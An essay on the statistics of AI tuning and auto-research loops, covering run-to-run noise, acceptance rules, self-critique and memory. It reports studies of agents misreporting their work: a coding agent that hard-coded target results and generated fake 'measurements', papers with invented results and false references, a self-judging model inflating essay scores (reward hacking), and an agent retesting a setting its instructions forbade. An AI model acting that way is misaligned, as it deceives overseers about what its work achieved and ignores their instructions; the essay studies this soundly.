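Suppose the point under the funnel where marbles tend to land also shifts before each drop, by a random step with variance τ². Without adjustment, the variance at drop *k* is σ² + *k*τ², which grows without limit. Full correction holds it at 2σ² + τ². Partial adjustment moves the funnel by only a fraction λ of the last error, and the variance settles at

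σ² + (λ²σ² + τ²) / (λ(2 − λ)).

The table compares the three policies for σ = 1.

| Adjustment after each drop | Variance, stable process | Variance at drop 100, process shifting with τ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| Full error | 2.00 | 2.04 |
| One fifth of the error | 1.11 | 1.22 |

Partial adjustment does little harm when the process is stable and prevents most of the damage when it shifts. Alternatively, the operator can use a control chart, plotting each result against two limits, usually three standard deviations either side of the mean, and looking for a cause only when a result falls outside them. If the results follow a normal distribution, about one in 370 falls outside three-standard-deviation limits by chance. Singer and Ben-Gal, in *The Funnel Experiment*, point out that feedback rules make successive results depend on one another, whereas ordinary charts assume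 they are independent. The limits should therefore come from a period without adjustments.

Macgregor's objection applies to an agent that tunes a live database, because the workload changes during the day. It applies less to Karpathy's loop, where the data and the evaluator stay the same.

### From the funnel to tuning agents

In its critique, an agent can name a cause for any difference between two runs, even one due only to chance. Its next change then corrects a fault that may not exist, much as an adjustment under rule 2 does.

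Deming's funnel is an analogy here, so his variances do not carry over to agents. The funnel moves after every drop, while a loop with an acceptance rule replaces its current best configuration only after an apparent gain. Unlike someone moving the funnel, an agent also does not know in advance what effect its change will have.

The acceptance rule gives some protection against accepting changes by luck. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, calculated how many changes a loop would accept if all configurations were equally good and their scoring errors were independent. The *i*th score is the best so far with probability 1/*i*, so with *N* proposals after the starting configuration, the expected number of accepted changes is 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(*N*+1). This equals 2.9 for 25 proposals, 4.2 for 99 and 6.5 for 1,000. It grows slowly because later candidates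 must beat the earlier lucky scores. The formula gives about 4 for Karpathy's run of 83 experiments, which kept 15 changes, and about 6 for the campaign of 700, which kept about 20. Luck alone is therefore a poor explanation for most of those changes, although the calculation can't identify which ones were real improvements.

A loop loses this protection if it scores the incumbent again in every round, because an equally good candidate then scores higher about half the time. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, analysed a worse case, in which every proposal is slightly harmful and the loop draws new validation cases each round. Suppose each proposal lowers true accuracy by one point, and the measured difference has a standard deviation of two points. The loop accepts 31% of the proposals. After 20 rounds, it has accepted about six proposals and reported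 a total gain of about eight points, while true accuracy has fallen by about six points.

Experiments confirm that agents accept many useless changes. In *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026), a separate language model proposed changes to the prompts of small Qwen2.5 models that solved school mathematics problems. The experiment used 40 problems to score the changes and 120 others to audit them. The Qwen models sampled their answers at random, and no large improvement was available. Loops that kept every change with a higher score accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72% to 100% of these brought no gain in the audit. The smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy. None of the largest model's changes helped, but its accuracy did not fall. The experiment had only three runs per model, and an audit of 120 problems can miss a small gain.

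The evidence that this wandering does damage is weaker. Hu and Tang saw a similar decline in exploratory runs on a banking-query classification task, but not in eight runs they had planned in advance. The planned runs ended 0.6 ± 0.7 points below their starting accuracy, while the loops' own scores rose by 12.5 points.

In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) report the closest measured parallel to the doubled variance of rule 2. They gave web-browsing agents a memory for recording lessons after each task. Across two memory methods and 12 groups of tasks, the standard deviation between runs rose in 17 of 24 comparisons, fell in five and stayed the same in two. Each standard deviation is a rough estimate because there were only three runs per condition. The agents were also collecting advice rather than tuning parameters, so the study supports the analogy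 only indirectly.

### Estimating the noise

An engineer can measure the noise by running one unchanged configuration several times with new seeds and calculating the standard deviation of the scores. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the benchmark's 1,000 items implied a sampling error of ±3.4 points, but the variation between training runs was about twice as large, so an error bar based only on the number of items would have been much too narrow.

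The estimate of σ is uncertain. If the scores are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for σ extends from 0.69 to 1.83 times the estimate after ten runs, and from 0.52 to 6.3 times after three.

Evaluation noise can make a model's results change even without training. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, tested an untrained copy of Qwen3-8B twice on 200 mathematics problems, always taking its most probable next word. Between the two tests, the model appeared to learn six problems and lose nine. Most such changes disappeared when the server processed requests one at a time instead of in batches. Xu and colleagues also found that a single comparison can understate the noise. A measure of newly solved problems was zero in one comparison of the unchanged model with itself but averaged 5.8% over 110 such comparisons.

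Noise matters more as a search proceeds. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026), the choice of settings caused more variation than the seed in 92% of cases, but among the best quarter of configurations, the two caused comparable variation. The available gains also shrink. *Rehearse* (2026) examined logs of agents improving machine-learning code and found that 70% of changes helped in the first two iterations and 43% from the sixth onwards. The average gain from a successful change fell from 3.6% to 0.3%.

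### How many runs a comparison needs

If each of two configurations has *n* runs, the difference between their average scores has variance 2σ²/*n*. To detect a true difference of δ, the engineer needs

*n* = 2(*z*₁ + *z*₂)²σ²/δ²

runs of each. The value *z*₁ sets the risk of a false alarm and is 1.96 for a two-sided error rate of 5%. The value *z*₂ sets the chance of detecting a real difference and is 0.84 for 80%. With σ = 0.005 and δ = 0.003, the formula gives 2 × 7.85 × 2.78 ≈ 44 runs of each configuration.

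| True difference, with σ = 0.005 | Runs of each configuration | Total time at five minutes per run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 4 | 40 minutes |
| 0.005 | 16 | 2 hours 40 minutes |
| 0.003 | 44 | 7 hours 20 minutes |
| 0.001 | 393 | 65 hours 30 minutes |

The formula treats σ as known. Estimating it from the same runs adds one or two runs to each configuration.

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many runs. Confirming a gain of 0.003 would take most of a night in which the loop could have tried 88 new configurations. But if the loop runs each configuration only once, a change that truly improves the score by 0.003 will look worse than the current best configuration about a third of the time.

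### Paired seeds, thresholds and finalists

A paired comparison runs both configurations with the same seeds and compares their scores seed by seed. If the paired scores have correlation ρ, the required number of runs is multiplied by 1 − ρ, so a correlation of 0.5 reduces it from 44 to 22. Pairing reduces the number only if seeds that score well with one configuration also tend to score well with the other. Thomas (2026), in *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i*, trained seven more models to check gains as small as 0.3% and found that the initial weights mattered far more than later randomness in training. Pairing may therefore work best when both configurations can start from the same weights, which is usually impossible when they differ in network size.

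ZayxShawn's PACE test pairs validation cases instead of seeds and counts only the cases that exactly one of the two configurations gets right. A notional stake starts at 1, grows by half when the candidate is right, and shrinks by half when the incumbent is right. The loop accepts the candidate if the stake reaches 20, which takes eight wins if the candidate never loses. A given candidate that is no better than the incumbent has at most a 5% chance of passing, however often the program checks the stake. When ZayxShawn planted one large improvement among useless changes, the test accepted only that improvement and used about 18% fewer evaluations than a loop that kept every change with a higher score. When the available gain was only 18 points, the test captured 14.

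This test does not account for training seeds. Google's *A scientific approach to improving model performance* warns that randomness in training can produce a statistically significant difference between two models with identical settings, so an agent that retrains a model for each trial still needs repeated runs.

Requiring a candidate to beat the incumbent by a minimum margin takes no extra runs once the run-to-run standard deviation, σ, is known. With one run of each configuration, a margin of σ lets through 24% of candidates that are only as good as the incumbent, and a margin of 2σ lets through 8%. But if σ is 0.005, a candidate with a real gain of 0.003 would pass the 2σ margin only 16% of the time.

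Hu and Tang give a formula for the threshold that maximises the expected gain from a single decision:

threshold = −μ*e*²/*s*²

Here μ is the average true effect of a proposal, *s* is the standard deviation of those true effects, and *e* is the standard error of the measured difference. If proposals lower the score by one point on average and both *s* and *e* are two points, the threshold is one point. If *s* is only one point, the threshold rises to four points. The formula assumes independent errors and new validation cases for every decision.

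Stricter rules did not improve results over complete runs. In Hu and Tang's planned experiments with 16 validation cases, a rule calibrated with this model ended 2.1 ± 1.1 points below keeping the best score, and choosing a candidate on half of the cases and confirming it on the other half ended 1.6 ± 1.2 points below. One possible reason is that a best score inflated by luck is already harder for new candidates to beat. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) also found smaller gains with a stricter rule. Over 30 runs, keeping the best score gained 7.04 points on average despite some false acceptances, while a rule with a standard correction for multiple tests gained 2.35.

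Rerunning only the leading configurations keeps the search fast. Jain and Linares (2026), in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy*, had an agent tune controllers for simulated spacecraft. They measured the standard deviation (σ) of the score over ten runs of an unchanged baseline, let the agent search with single runs, and then reran the leading configurations with new seeds. They counted a result only if its new average beat the baseline by at least 2σ. On a docking task, the configuration with the best single score, 0.33, averaged 0.61 over ten new seeds (lower is better). Another configuration averaged 0.38 and replaced it. The reruns must use new seeds because the score that put a configuration in the lead was partly luck.

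Google similarly advises rerunning the best trial before adopting a change, but says that demanding complete certainty is a mistake. The gain should be worth the complexity the change adds.

### Which gains have replicated

Some gains from Karpathy's loop lasted and others did not. In one session, the agent changed the random seed from 42 to 137 and kept the change because the score improved. In a later session, the new seed did not help, and neither did gradually raising the learning rate at the start of training, which had helped before. *Auto-research*, by adlrocha, quotes Karpathy's comment that "these things are fragile." Yet the combined changes from the longer campaign did speed up training of a larger model. In *How I Built Eval Tools for Karpathy's Autoresearch*, the developer Dean Sharon describes ending about 700 experiments with six "improvements" and no confidence in any of them,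 because the loop does not estimate its noise.

Large gains have held up better. Jain and Linares confirmed improvements of 15σ and 5.2σ on their two spacecraft tasks, though the poor baselines left plenty of room for improvement. In *OpenJarvis* (2026), language models searched for better configurations of a system built on a smaller model. Across three searches with different seeds, the standard deviation of final accuracy averaged 1.4 points, while the gains were 13 to 32 points.

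Smaller gains are less certain. The better of the two memory methods that Ye and colleagues tested raised success on one web-browsing benchmark by 1.5 points, but the gain was not statistically significant over three runs (*p* = 0.23). *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) reports that its most distinctive result did not replicate. It also calculates, from the size of gains published in its field and the variation between its own runs, that a single run would show the wrong direction for such a gain almost half the time.

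An agent that edits code adds another source of luck, because one idea can have many implementations. In *The Implementation Lottery*, Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) compared programs selected for their scores with new programs written from the same ideas. The selected programs scored about 0.4 accuracy points higher on average, so some of their advantage came from the particular code. Rerunning a program with new seeds would not reveal this.

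Few researchers repeat the whole search. Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined 90 studies of systems described as recursively self-improving and found that 22% tested the results of two or more complete reruns. In a random sample that people coded by hand, the figure was 14%. Jain and Linares ran one search per task, then retrained the chosen controllers with ten new seeds. Their results show that those controllers train reliably, but not that the agent would find equally good ones in another search.

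## Self-critique in place of measurement

The agent in the earlier example compared two learning rates using measured scores, but its explanation that the model had been learning too slowly did not come from measurements. Grounding is the traceable link between a stated reason for a change and a quantity that a run measured.

The agent's reason would be grounded if the record showed how quickly the training error fell in both runs and a reader could find the log files with those figures. An agent can lose grounding in three ways, each of which needs a different check:

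- It judges a result without measuring it, for example by declaring that a shorter web page attracts more customers. Only a measurement can settle such a claim.
- It misreads a quantity that the run did measure, for example by treating a count of overlong answers as a sign of unstable training. The remedy is to define the quantity for the agent.
- It reports a number that no run produced. A reader can detect this by comparing the number with the output files or by repeating the run.

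### Self-criticism without outside feedback

*Self-Refine* (2023) introduced a loop in which one language model writes an answer, criticises it and rewrites it until it meets a stopping condition. The method uses three prompts and no training. *Reflexion* (2023) uses feedback from outside the model. After each attempt, the environment returns a score or a success signal, and the agent turns it into a written reflection and adds that to the prompt for the next attempt. The reported gains over strong baselines were 22 percentage points on AlfWorld decision-making tasks, 20% on a question-answering test and up to 11% on Python programming. A tuning agent resembles Reflexion because it comments on a score that an evaluator has computed.

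*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) separated the effect of a model's self-criticism from the effect of feedback on whether its answer was correct. A model answered a question, then reviewed its answer and answered again, for up to two rounds. In one condition, a program compared each answer with the correct one and stopped the loop as soon as the model was right. In the other, the model decided for itself whether to keep its answer.

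| Model and test | Accuracy of first answer | After self-correction, stopped by the correct answer | After two rounds of self-correction alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

Stopping at the correct answer prevents the model from replacing it with a wrong one. Without this stopping rule, GPT-3.5 changed right answers to wrong ones on the mathematics test more often than it corrected wrong ones. Huang and colleagues concluded that Reflexion's gains on questions depended on access to the correct answers. In a tuning loop that receives a score, this criticism applies only to the parts of the critique that the score doesn't settle.

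The experiments give stronger evidence that self-correction failed to help than that it did harm. The GPT-4 results come from 200 questions per test. With one review prompt, GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy in mathematics fell only from 91.5% to 91.0%, a difference of one question.

Huang and colleagues also found that some of Self-Refine's reported benefit came from a weak first prompt. On a constrained writing task, the review prompt gave instructions that the first prompt had left out, and self-correction raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. When the first prompt included the full instructions, the first answer scored 81.8 and self-correction lowered it to 75.1. Debate among several critics was also less accurate than a majority vote with the same number of responses. Three copies of GPT-3.5 that debated mathematics problems reached 83.0% accuracy with nine responses, while a vote over nine independent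 responses reached 88.2%.

Repeated self-criticism can also inflate a score. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had one model act as both author and judge of college application essays, starting from 23 written by humans. In each of five rounds, the judge scored the essay from 1 to 10 and suggested changes, and the author rewrote it. Human readers scored the essays against the same rubric, and no reader saw two versions of one essay. With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose and then levelled off, while the human scores fell in the last round. As judge, GPT-4 also gave scores that were too high, but the human scores rose in later rounds.

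The shared conversation caused much of the gap. A copy of GPT-3.5 that had not seen the earlier rounds gave scores close to the human ones. When the author and the judge saw different numbers of earlier rounds, the difference between the judge's scores and the human readers' scores was no longer statistically significant. A tuning loop could apply this by giving its judge the configuration and the measurements but not the agent's earlier critiques.

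Later researchers have narrowed the original finding. *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) contradicted Huang and colleagues. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning to train models to correct themselves, whereas Huang and colleagues had only prompted them to. A study cited in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) reported that models could not find reasoning errors but could correct them once told where they were. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) still described a "blind spot" in self-correction. Current models routinely check their reasoning before they answer, so GPT-4's losses on school mathematics are a poor guide to their arithmetic. But a tuning critique is usually about how a system will behave, and rereading the critique provides no new information about that.

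### An experiment with three evaluators

In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, a pilot study from July 2026, Park and Choi tested what happens when a loop relies on different kinds of judgment. An agent edited a website's sign-up pages to attract more sign-ups. A simulator replaced real visitors and calculated the number of sign-ups from four features: whether the page had a clear button inviting visitors to join, the size of the page, the number of steps and the length of the text. The simulator reused the same random numbers within a run, so chance could not turn a loss into a gain. Park and Choi verified at the start of every run that the agent had no access to the simulator.

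The agent, its tools, the task and the limit of six cycles stayed the same throughout. Only the evaluator that decided which changes to keep was different:

- The self-evaluator accepted a change if the agent had edited the files and explained why the edit was an improvement.
- The text judge was a stronger model than the agent. It read the agent's summary, the complete files, the differences from the current version and its own earlier verdicts. Its prompt demanded evidence, told it to reject by default and warned that decorative additions could reduce sign-ups.
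- The outside evaluator accepted a change only if the simulated number of sign-ups rose, and it told the agent the new number.

After a rejection, the program restored the last accepted version. Each evaluator was used in three runs, which gave 18 cycles per evaluator and 54 in total. The agent claimed an improvement in every cycle, but in 56% of them the number of sign-ups stayed the same or fell. This percentage was the same under all three evaluators, so the agent was proposing changes of similar quality and the results depended on which ones the evaluator kept. The counts in the table are calculated from the rates that Park and Choi report.

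| Result over three runs | Self-evaluator | Text judge | Outside evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful changes accepted | 8 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Unhelpful changes accepted | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Share of accepted changes that were unhelpful | 56% | 44% | 0% |
| Highest number of sign-ups reached (mean) | 95.0 | 100.0 | 113.0 |
| Final number of sign-ups (mean) | 76.7 | 86.7 | 113.0 |

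The original pages attracted 33.3 sign-ups on average, so the site improved under every evaluator, but under the self-evaluator it ended 19% below the best state it had reached. In one run, for example, the agent removed two unnecessary steps, rewrote the landing page and dropped an email verification step, and sign-ups rose from 33 to 104. It then added a line about other users, an email box and a customer quotation, all common ways to increase sign-ups. The self-evaluator accepted all three, but sign-ups fell to 91.

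The text judge wrongly accepted a styled banner with a list of benefits as a clean change, and the larger page lost 23 sign-ups. It also wrongly rejected two rewrites for suspected broken links, although they would have added 15 and 16 sign-ups. The judge could work out page size and text length from the files, but the files had no data on how strongly each feature affected sign-ups.

The outside evaluator has a perfect record by definition, because it used the same count that Park and Choi used to decide which changes had helped. For the same reason, its final result could never be below its highest. The informative results are the error rates of the other two evaluators and the levels the sites reached.

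#### The control task and the accept-or-reject variant

On a control task, the agent had to meet five requirements that anyone could check in the files, such as including an email field, using exactly three steps and keeping the text between 40 and 80 words. The text judge made no errors on this task, and the gap between it and the outside evaluator disappeared. The self-evaluator still accepted every change, although half of the changes achieved nothing. In an earlier version of the experiment, part of the judge's input was cut off, and 17% of the changes the judge accepted were unhelpful. That rate fell to zero once the judge received the complete files, the differences and its past verdicts, so missing information had caused those errors too.

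The control supports the idea that the judge does well when it can read the evidence directly. But counting requirements is also easier than predicting how visitors will behave, and the unhelpful changes on the control task had no effect, whereas those the judge accepted on the main task did harm.

Park and Choi also ran a variant in which the outside evaluator returned only "accept" or "reject" and hid the number of sign-ups. The three runs ended at 122, 104 and 104, an average of 110.0. The three runs with full feedback had ended at 130, 117 and 92, an average of 113.0. The benefit therefore seems to come mainly from the evaluator's decisions about what to keep. Hiding the numbers also reveals less about the evaluator's data, as in the Ladder.

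This result is hard to reconcile with AgentHPOBench, where an agent gained almost three times as much when it could see its earlier measurements. But the difference of 3 sign-ups has a standard error of about 13, so the experiment could easily have missed a real advantage of 20. The website also had a few large, obvious improvements that an agent could find without numerical feedback.

#### Limits of the pilot

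The pilot used one open-ended task, one agent model and one judge model. The judge accepted 5 of 8 helpful changes and 4 of 10 unhelpful ones. A difference that large would often arise by chance (Fisher's exact test gives *p* = 0.64, treating the decisions as independent), so the pilot can't establish whether the judge was better than guessing. Of the 9 changes the judge accepted, 4 were unhelpful (44%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 14% to 79%).

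Park and Choi chose the simulator's weights, which determine how often a plausible change does harm, so other weights would have produced different error rates. The simulator also responds immediately and without noise. Measurements on a real website are noisy, so an evaluator that accepted every increase would accept many that were due to chance.

Park and Choi also changed their main definition of an error after registering it. The registered draft counted an accepted change as an error only if it had exactly zero effect. Under that definition, all three evaluators had an error rate of zero, because every unhelpful change accepted on the main task had reduced sign-ups. The new definition also counts harmful changes, which makes more sense, and Park and Choi disclosed the amendment. They describe the pilot as exploratory because they had not finished freezing their registration.

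The motivating case was a commercial web service where an agent loop ran for about six weeks. The loop accepted all 57 cycles it evaluated, while visits, sign-ups and payments stayed at zero or did not grow. When an outside check began to require real results, the agent switched from writing analyses to releasing changes. This was a single anonymised case without a comparison group.

### Whether a better judge would be enough

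Park and Choi's argument concerns the transcript, which is the record of what the agent wrote, did and read. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. For an open-ended goal in the real world, the evidence of success lies outside the transcript.
2. A judge that reads only the transcript cannot see that evidence.
3. Therefore, a better judge of the transcript does not suffice.

The first premise holds for some goals, such as sign-ups on a website, but fails for others, such as the control task. In a tuning loop such as Karpathy's, it holds in part. The evaluator prints the score into the transcript, so a judge can see whether it improved. The transcript does not contain the configuration's true performance on new cases, or the results of runs that nobody has done. A claim about why the score improved often depends on such runs. Park and Choi accept that a judge can work well when the evidence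 is visible, and they cite EvilGenie (Gabor and colleagues, 2025), in which a language-model judge was highly effective at detecting cheating in code.

The second premise is right that a judge cannot see the evidence, but the judge may still be able to predict it. In all nine runs on the main task, the agent's first change increased sign-ups, so general knowledge was a good guide to the large, obvious improvements. The agent in the October 2026 comparison of optimisers also did worse when it no longer knew what the settings meant. The conclusion therefore needs a further premise, that predictions from general knowledge are too inaccurate to decide which changes to keep. Park and Choi support this premise with research on website experiments, where, by some reports, about two thirds of the ideas experts found plausible had no benefit or did harm. Their own 18 judge decisions are too few to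 add much support.

The pilot's text judge also received no feedback on whether its earlier verdicts were right. A judge given the measured effects of past changes could learn which features mattered, as a Bayesian optimiser does. Its predictions would then be based on measurements, even if the current change was never measured. The pilot did not test such a judge.

A judge can still be wrong when the evidence is visible. All the evidence of an essay's quality is in its text, yet GPT-3.5 overrated essays it had helped revise. Park and Choi also cite a 2026 study by Advani in which no combination of five judges and five prompts reliably detected agents that falsely claimed to have finished a task. So the quality of the judge still matters, even if a better judge can't make up for a missing measurement.

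The second premise does not hold for a judge that can run code. In a tuning loop, such a judge could retrain both configurations with new seeds and compare their scores. The scores would still be noisy, so confirming a small gain could take dozens of runs of each configuration. For a goal like real sign-ups, running code helps only if the judge can reach the live data or set up an experiment with visitors. Park and Choi did not test such a judge. The argument therefore supports the narrower conclusion that more careful reading can't replace a missing measurement, though a judge that can make the measurement may be enough.

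A text judge can still be useful alongside an outside evaluator because it can assess whether the measured number is still the right one to increase. When the agent removed the email verification step, simulated sign-ups rose and the outside evaluator counted this as progress. The text judge rejected the same kind of change because it would add unverified sign-ups, which a real business might not want.

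### Misread measurements

An agent can be given the right metric and still misinterpret it. Fang, Zhu and colleagues (*LLMZERO*, 2026) built an agent that tunes the reinforcement learning of language models. It reads training metrics and plots, diagnoses problems and changes several settings at a time. In June 2026, they reported that even the latest models often misinterpreted these metrics, so they added explanations of 12 metrics to the prompt.

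In the main example, language models consistently confused two metrics with similar names. The first, policy clipping, is the share of updates that reach the training algorithm's limit on how far one update can change the model. The second, the response-length clip ratio, is the share of answers that the program cuts off at the maximum length.

The confusion can lead an agent to make the wrong change. In a chemistry experiment, the share of answers that reached the maximum length rose from 3% to 8%. The agent, which had the explanations, correctly concluded that the model needed more room and raised the limit from 6,144 to 7,168 tokens. An agent that mistook the 8% for policy clipping might have lowered the learning rate instead. Checking that the number in its critique existed would not catch this error, because the number would be real and from the correct run.

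Fang and colleagues did not report an experiment that removed only the explanations, so it is unclear how much they helped. When they removed all the diagnostic metrics and left the agent with only the reward, test accuracy fell from 61.5% to 49.5% in a search that trained a small model on music-theory questions. Each figure comes from 200 questions and has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the loss is probably real, though its size is uncertain. The agent's ability also mattered. With all the metrics available, accuracy was 61.5% when the agent ran Claude Opus 4.8, 55.5% with Sonnet 4.6 and 39.5% with Haiku 4.5. Ordinary training without search reached 44.0%, so the Haiku agent's search may have been worse than no search.

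The diagnostics were also useful when the score was misleading. On a set of science questions, validation accuracy rose slightly after one change while the hidden test accuracy fell. The agent detected that entropy, a measure of how varied the model's outputs are, had dropped from a healthy range of 0.7–0.8 to about 0.2. It loosened several settings, and test accuracy recovered.

Fang and colleagues took the best sequence of settings on each of four tasks, checked every observation in the agent's diagnoses, and found no errors. Of the 13 changes in these sequences, 11 improved the validation score. This overstates the agent's usual success rate, because the search had already selected the sequences that scored best.

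Correct observations do not prove the agent's explanation of them. On a larger version of the music-theory task, the agent tightened several settings and validation accuracy fell from 70.0% to 67.2%. It correctly observed that accuracy had stopped rising and that the algorithm was clipping fewer updates. It concluded that the settings were too restrictive and loosened five of them, and accuracy rose to 83.0%. But the restrictive phase had lasted 20 training steps and the next one lasted 100, so longer training could explain part of the gain. One more training phase, continuing with the restrictive settings for 100 steps, would have tested the agent's explanation, but no run included one.

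An engineer can test for misreading before a search begins by giving the agent logs from runs with a known fault, such as a length limit that is far too low. The agent passes if it names the fault and proposes a suitable change. Clearer metric names would also help, since "share of answers cut off" is harder to confuse with policy clipping than "clip ratio".

### Numbers that no run produced

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents' reports disagree with the agents' own files. Three agents each carried out three projects on each of 13 computer-science topics, from idea to finished paper, producing 117 papers in total. Two of the researchers compared each paper with its code, logs and results.

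| Agent | Papers that did not match their files | Papers with false references | Papers with too little experimental evidence | Average time per project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 5% | 8% | 41% | 6.8 hours |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | 31% | 36% | 26% | 13.0 hours |
| Kimi Code with K2.5 | 77% | 72% | 82% | 4.1 hours |

Zhang and colleagues counted a paper as mismatched if it contained invented results, described a component that the code lacked, or gave settings that differed from those in the configuration file. The rates are therefore an upper limit on the share of papers with invented results. One Claude Code paper reported testing 87 programs, but its files supported only 20. Codex's low rate came partly from caution, since it often ran narrow experiments and described them as pilots. Its numbers were usually real but often did not support a broad conclusion.

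The clearest case of invented results was in a Kimi Code paper on image recognition. The agent had written target results into the code, which generated the "measurements" for each run by adding random variation to them. Such numbers can pass simple checks because they can match the results file and they vary between runs as real measurements do. Only someone who reads the code or reruns the described experiment can discover that no model produced them.

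The agents' reviews of their own work did not prevent these problems. During each project, the agent scored its own experiments and revised them if the score was too low. Kimi Code's scores rose in 91% of these revisions, by an average of 2.2 points. Yet most of its papers did not match their files, and Zhang and colleagues judged that none of the 117 papers met the standard of a leading conference.

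An automated reviewer that read only the papers gave the Claude Code papers an average of 5.45 out of 10. Three agents that could also read the code and logs scored them 0.85 points lower. The difference was 0.42 points for the Codex papers and 0.86 for the Kimi Code papers. Access to the code and logs may not explain the whole difference, because the reviewers and their instructions also differed.

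Access to the files also didn't make the reviewers agree. Across the same 117 papers, Codex gave an average score of 2.89 and Kimi Code gave 5.69, although both had instructions to compare every number in the tables with the results file. The reviewers had read-only access and were inspecting existing results rather than producing new ones, so the study gives only indirect evidence about a judge that can repeat an experiment.

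Invented numbers are easier to guard against in a tuning loop than in a research agent, because a tuning loop usually depends on one score. If a script reads that score directly from the evaluator and applies the acceptance rule, an invented number in the agent's critique can't get a change accepted. The invented number can still influence the agent's next proposal or appear in its final report, unless a record links each reported number to the file and run that produced it.

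## Long campaigns: forgotten failures and stalled searches

A language model retains nothing between calls, so a tuning agent can use results from earlier trials only if the loop puts them in its prompt. The prompt can't exceed a fixed length, the model's context window, and a campaign of several weeks produces more logs than fit. An engineer therefore has to decide what to include. The agent may retry a failed change if the prompt omits the earlier trial. But filling the prompt with logs may make the relevant result hard to find, and the agent may rely on an old explanation that was wrong.

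### Too little history

In *Bilevel Autoresearch*, Qu and Lu (2026) ran a plain loop on Karpathy's task three times, using a DeepSeek model and 30 trials per run. As they describe it, the prompt contained the best script so far and the settings the model could change, but no list of rejected trials. All three runs went almost the same way. The model first tried a larger batch, which failed. It then reduced the weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and changed the attention pattern, and both changes helped. From the fourth trial on, it kept proposing those last two changes, with up to 22 rejections in a row.

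An agent that explores several branches at once can also repeat its errors, because the branches don't share a record of them. In *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents*, Au, Acherjee and colleagues (2026) tested AIDE, an agent that keeps a tree of candidate programs, on nine prediction tasks. In 46% of its steps, AIDE hit a bug it had already hit in the same run. The researchers then gave all branches a shared list of calls that crash and their known fixes, and added a rule to abandon any branch that timed out. Repeated bugs fell to 7.8% of steps, and the number of runs that would have placed in the top 10% of the human leaderboard rose from 22 to 38 out of 90.

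*The Between-Round Decision in Autonomous Research* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) varies how much history a language model is given when it decides, after each round, whether to refine the best solution, extend it or start again. On a forecasting task, the error fell from 0.4299 with no history to 0.4244 with the last round and 0.4172 with the full log. Accuracy on an image task rose from 83.71% to 84.01% and 84.63% across the same settings. The paper reports one result per setting and no measure of variation between runs. The version without history also had to restart from the original code every round, so it lost the best solution as well as the record. The "full" log had one line for each of at most ten rounds and details of only the last five.

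### Too much history

Many agents store lessons as well as results. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe how a wrong lesson can return after it is deleted. The agent writes a mistaken rule and follows it in later tasks, so the records of those tasks contain the mistake. After the rule is deleted, the agent can derive it again from those records.

They tested this on household, shopping and science tasks with three models. Agents that stored only records of past attempts succeeded in 53.5% of new tasks, compared with 49.0% for agents that stored only lessons and 49.3% for agents that stored both. The best version, at 59.9%, kept the records, wrote new guidance for each task when it seemed useful, and discarded that guidance afterward. In four direct comparisons, discarding the guidance beat storing it by 3 to 28 points. None of these tasks involved tuning,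 where each trial returns a score that can contradict a lesson, so storing lessons may do less harm there.

Records can also mislead an agent. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) reports that a driving agent's performance dropped rapidly within 500 tasks when its stored examples contained errors.

### Amazon's twelve-week study

In *AutoResearch at Production Scale*, Chandran, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran Karpathy's loop for twelve weeks on two parts of Amazon's book recommendation system, with more than 220 trials in total.

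System A learned a list of numbers for each book, so that books the same customers buy lie close together. Its score, Recall@6, is the share of customers' next purchases that are among the six nearest books. A trial took 9 to 19 hours on several GPUs.

System B gave each book a multi-level code, in which similar books share the first levels. Its main score was weighted coherence, 0.5*L*₁ + 0.3*L*₂ + 0.2*L*₃, where *L*₁, *L*₂ and *L*₃ are the average similarity of books that share the first one, two or three levels. A trial took 6 to 52 minutes on one GPU and cost about 1/760 as much as a trial of System A.

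The group identified five failure modes.

| Failure mode | What went wrong | System A (60+ trials) | System B (150+ trials) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure fragility | Crashes and timeouts used up trials without giving a usable score | 18% of trials | 37% of trials in the worst run |
| Memory decay | The agent retested changes that had already failed | About 5 incidents | At least 6 incidents |
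| Stagnation | The agent kept making small variations on an exhausted idea | 5 or more trials | 5 or more trials |
| Cost asymmetry | The agent ignored the cost of a trial when choosing it | No count given | 10 trials wasted |
| Metric fixation | The agent pursued the score without asking whether it was the right one | Not applicable, as there was one score | No run out of 15 met all three targets |

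In the clearest case of memory decay, the agent repeatedly tested training for 100 epochs, or complete passes through the data, even though this had caused overfitting in System B and its instructions said not to test the setting again. It did so at least six times over several runs, reasoning each time that the circumstances were now different. Chandran and colleagues blame the limited context window, the lack of a lasting record of failures and the agent's tendency to rationalise. The lack of a record can't explain this case, because the warning was in the instructions. A script that rejected such configurations would have been more reliable than a written instruction to avoid them.

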